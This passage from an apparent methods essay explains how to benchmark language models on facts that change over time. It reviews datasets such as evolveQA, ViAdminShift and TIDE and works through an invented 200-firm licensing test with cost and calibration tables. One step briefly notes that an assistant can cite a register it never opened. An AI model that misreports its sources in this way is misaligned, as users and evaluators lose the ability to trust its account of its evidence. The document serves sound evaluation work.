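A low score on changed facts could mean that a model is out of date or that the subject is difficult. Controls, which are similar questions whose answers have not changed, help to separate the two. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) included controls in evolveQA, which has 922 questions from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. Each model's answer key ends at its stated cutoff, so no model loses marks for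 later events.

In the reported tests, 12 models scored 6 to 31 percentage points lower on changing facts than on the controls when answering in their own words. Two small models showed almost no drop on the Microsoft questions, but they got fewer than one in five right in either set. The controls also covered different products and outbreaks, so part of the gap may be because the questions about changing facts were harder.

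On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and replaced 10,035 local units, here called wards, with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* has 7,995 questions about these changes, grouped by whether the province changed and whether the ward did. Provinces and wards that stayed the same serve as controls. Where the answer changed, the answer key also includes the old one, so a tester can tell an outdated answer from any other mistake.

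Only 20 of the 67 models tested had information about the reform, and most of those gave the old answer when the question had no date. The position of the date mattered too. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province 68 to 100 per cent of the time when step-by-step reasoning was off and today's date was in the system prompt. Seven of eight models never gave only the old province when reasoning was on and the question included "as of" plus the date. A tester should therefore put the date where the finished assistant will have it.

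### Amended legal documents

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to licensing with TIDE, a benchmark of 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025. An amendment to a customs rule states what it replaces and when it takes effect, and the earlier rule remains the right answer to questions about earlier dates.

Nine models answered questions from memory, then with clauses found by search, and finally with the right documents supplied. GPT-5.2's average score rose from 35.4 to 57.1 to 68.5 per cent, the last being the highest of any model. The gap between search and supplied documents was widest when the model had to put several changes in order. GPT-5.2 did this correctly for 66.2 per cent of questions with the documents but 31.4 per cent with search, which often missed part of the history.

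If the right answer has one date, a reply with the wrong date scores zero, and a reply with the right date but the wrong meaning scores half. Models did worst when the prompt began by confidently stating the wrong version. The best score was 27.6 per cent, even with the right documents supplied. This low score fits the earlier results on stale-document poisoning. That task had only 116 questions.

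### How a good score can mislead

A system can score well by assuming that nothing has changed, as noted for FinDendro. Tan, Ng and Bing (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models*, found that 70.69 per cent of TempLAMA's questions have the subject's most frequent answer, so a model could answer them correctly while ignoring the year. The controls in *ViAdminShift* show this problem. Seven small models that did not know about the reform correctly answered 73 to 91 per cent of the questions where nothing had changed, but only 0 to 1 per cent of those where both the province and the ward had changed.

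Testing only changed facts rewards models that wrongly treat current facts as outdated. In one TIDE task, models judged whether a statement about a customs rule was accurate. Working from memory, GPT-5.2 flagged 91.8 per cent of the statements that Sobhani and colleagues had altered. But its accuracy over all statements was 58.6 per cent, which implies that it accepted only about 23 per cent of the true ones. Adding a date to a question can cause a similar error. When the Vietnamese questions included a date after the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 lost 18 to 21 percentage points on wards whose province had not changed, because they assigned those wards to a neighbouring province.

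Answer keys also go out of date. One benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a mark. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the keys of five popular benchmarks with current information from the web. By July 2025, between 24 and 64 per cent of the answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date. Across eight models, up-to-date answers were marked wrong on 8 to 24 per cent of those questions. The web search that supplied the current answers was only about 90 per cent accurate, so some of these disagreements are probably search errors.

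A test should use open questions, because multiple choice can hide stale answers and a house buyer does not supply a list of possible statuses. The models in evolveQA chose the current answer 53 to 76 per cent of the time when it was among the options, but gave it only 12 to 51 per cent of the time when they answered in their own words. Depending on the subject, they picked the current option for 32 to 45 per cent of the questions to which they had written an outdated answer, though some of those choices must have been guesses.

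### What the benchmarks leave out

RecencyQA and FinDendro, described earlier, test how fast answers change and when a model's knowledge ends, and STALE tests whether an assistant notices that one change implies another. Important kinds of status question remain largely untested:

| Status question | Closest existing test | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is this firm missing from the register? | TDBench's questions with no answer | Whether the list is complete enough for absence to mean "no" |
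| Has the regulator reinstated the firm? | TIDE, whose documents include reversals | A separate score for reversals |
| Does the licence cover this work in this place? | SituatedQA's questions about places | Limits on what a licence holder may do |
| Which decision applies when a court and a regulator disagree? | None of these benchmarks | The whole question |

The missing reinstatements matter most for Harlow and Pike. If every change in a test is permanent, a system that always picks the newest value it has seen can get the same score as one that never restores an old value.

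### Building a test from a register

A register with a dated history supplies both the questions and the answers. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Save a copy of the register on the day of the test. If the authority does not publish past decisions, start saving regular copies before the test, because a single copy may not show a suspension that has ended.
2. Sample firms that changed status after the model's effective cutoff, firms that did not, and firms that returned to an earlier status. Add names that are not on the register.
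3. Match each changed firm with an unchanged one of similar age, size and location. Match each reinstated firm with one suspended in the same month that is still suspended.
4. Write open questions that name the authority and the type of work. Do not give away the answer, as "has this suspended firm reopened?" would. ViAdminShift's makers had to exclude 779 questions from part of their analysis because the new name appeared in the question.
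5. Ask each question without retrieval, with the assistant's normal search, and with the register entry supplied. If the assistant fails only with its own search, the search is at fault. If it fails with the entry in front of it, the model is misreading it.
6. Score the status, as-of date, source and abstention separately. Check the source against the log of pages fetched, because an assistant can cite a register it never opened.

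An answer of "I don't know" is correct if the assistant had no usable evidence and wrong if the register entry was in its input. A developer can test both cases by repeating some questions with the register blocked.

If a small register has too few reinstatements to test, the tester can ask about the same firm on several past dates, although those questions are not independent. Cases where authorities conflict will be rarer still, so it is better to report a dozen of them individually than to give only an average.

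### An example with 200 firms

Suppose that a developer runs this test on 1 December 2026, using a model whose knowledge of licences ends in January. All the results below are invented. The developer asks whether the SRA currently licenses each firm, first from memory and then with web search. Each cell shows how many times the assistant answered "licensed", "not licensed" and "unknown", in that order:

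| Group | Right answer | Memory | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 licensed throughout | Licensed | 50 / 0 / 10 | 54 / 1 / 5 |
| 40 suspended, then reinstated | Licensed | 34 / 0 / 6 | 22 / 14 / 4 |
| 60 suspended and still suspended | Not licensed | 50 / 1 / 9 | 12 / 42 / 6 |
| 40 not on the register | Not licensed | 14 / 4 / 22 | 8 / 20 / 12 |

Harlow and Pike belongs in the second row, where answering from memory beats web search by 34 to 22. The third row shows that this lead is luck, because the assistant identified only one of the 60 suspensions from memory. If the developer gives credit only when the assistant is right about both firms in a matched pair, answering from memory can score at most 1 out of 40.

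Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to firms with and without a licence:

(share of licensed firms called "licensed" + share of other firms called "not licensed") / 2

This average is 44.5 per cent for memory ((84% + 5%)/2) and 69 per cent for web search ((76% + 62%)/2). Calling every firm licensed would score 50 per cent. Memory scores lower than that because "unknown" answers count as zero. Excluding those answers raises the scores to 54 and 80 per cent, so the developer should report both versions and the number of abstentions. In an ordinary sample, where 98 per cent of firms were licensed throughout and 2 per cent were suspended, plain accuracy would be 82 per cent for memory and 90 per cent for search, which hides most of the difference.

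An answer also needs the right as-of date and a citation to a page that supports both the status and the date. Suppose that 138 of the 200 web-search answers have the right status, 96 of those also have the right date, and 74 of those cite a supporting page. Then only 37 per cent of the answers are right in every respect.

These results allow for the costs of different errors too. As before, a false "licensed" costs £20,000 and a false "not licensed" £1,500. An "unknown" costs £50, because somebody has to phone the regulator. The test deliberately includes many suspended firms, so the developer has to weight each group by how often users ask about such firms:

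| Group | Questions per 1,000 | Average cost, memory | Average cost, web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed throughout | 960 | £8 | £29 |
| Reinstated | 5 | £8 | £530 |
| Still suspended | 20 | £16,674 | £4,005 |
| Not on the register | 15 | £7,028 | £4,015 |
| All questions | 1,000 | £447 | £171 |

Web search is much cheaper than memory, but sending every user to the regulator would cost only £50 a question. Web search would cost less than that only if a false "licensed" answer cost less than about £2,700. Balanced accuracy would not show this, because an assistant that always answered "unknown" would score zero. With these costs, the developer should connect the assistant to the register instead of improving its web search.

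### Checking confidence against the age of the evidence

The same 200 answers can show whether the assistant becomes less confident as its evidence gets older. The developer asks for a percentage with each answer and groups the 173 answers that gave a status by the date of the source, not the date of fetching. The last column uses the same question frequencies as the cost table:

| Age of source | Answers | Average confidence | Right in the test | Right after weighting |
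|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 70 | 95% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 1 to 6 months | 58 | 92% | 79% | 99% |
| Over 6 months | 45 | 90% | 56% | 93% |

Among the firms that users ask about, the assistant's 90 per cent confidence in answers from old sources is close to right. The unweighted results make it look badly overconfident because most firms in the test had changed status or were never on the register. Calibration should therefore use the weighted figures. The unweighted figures are still useful for setting the checking rule, because they show that errors are concentrated in answers from old sources.

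The weighting also makes some results depend heavily on single answers. Each answer about a firm licensed throughout counts as 16 questions, and one wrong answer about such a firm accounts for most of the shortfall in the last row. A reliable calibration check would need several hundred firms whose licence status did not change.

Even the simpler results are uncertain because the test covered so few firms. With web search, the system recognised 42 of the 60 continuing suspensions, or 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 58 to 80 per cent. The interval would be wider if one decision had changed many entries together. For example, the 518 removals from the US sanctions list in June 2025 are closer to one event than to 518 independent ones. *ViAdminShift* allows for this by grouping wards by their old province.

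Repeating the test shows how much the answers vary by chance. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same Vietnamese questions three times without a date, only 56 per cent of the questions got the same mark each time.

### Running the test again

An answer key from December would soon be wrong about the suspended firms. At the invented rate of one reinstatement per firm per year, about 13 of the 60 would have their licences back by March 2027. An assistant that correctly reported those reinstatements would lose about 13 marks against the old key. The developer should save the questions as templates and generate a new key from the register on the day of each run.

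Firms also have to move between groups. A firm suspended in December may belong with the reinstated firms in March, and a newer model's training data may include a suspension that came after the old model's cutoff. *EvoWiki* (2024), an automatically updated benchmark, handles this by classifying facts as stable, evolved or previously unknown relative to a model's cutoff.

A change in the score could come from the assistant or from the new answer key. To find out which, the developer can also run the old version on the new questions. If both versions do worse, the new questions are probably harder. This comparison needs some firms that appear in every run and a fresh sample kept private so that the questions do not end up in a later model's training data.

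Finally, the register may have been out of date during the test. A month after each run, the developer can look for decisions that took effect before the test but reached the register after it. If the answer key includes both the date a decision took effect (valid time) and the date the register recorded it (record time), the developer can count these cases separately from the assistant's mistakes.
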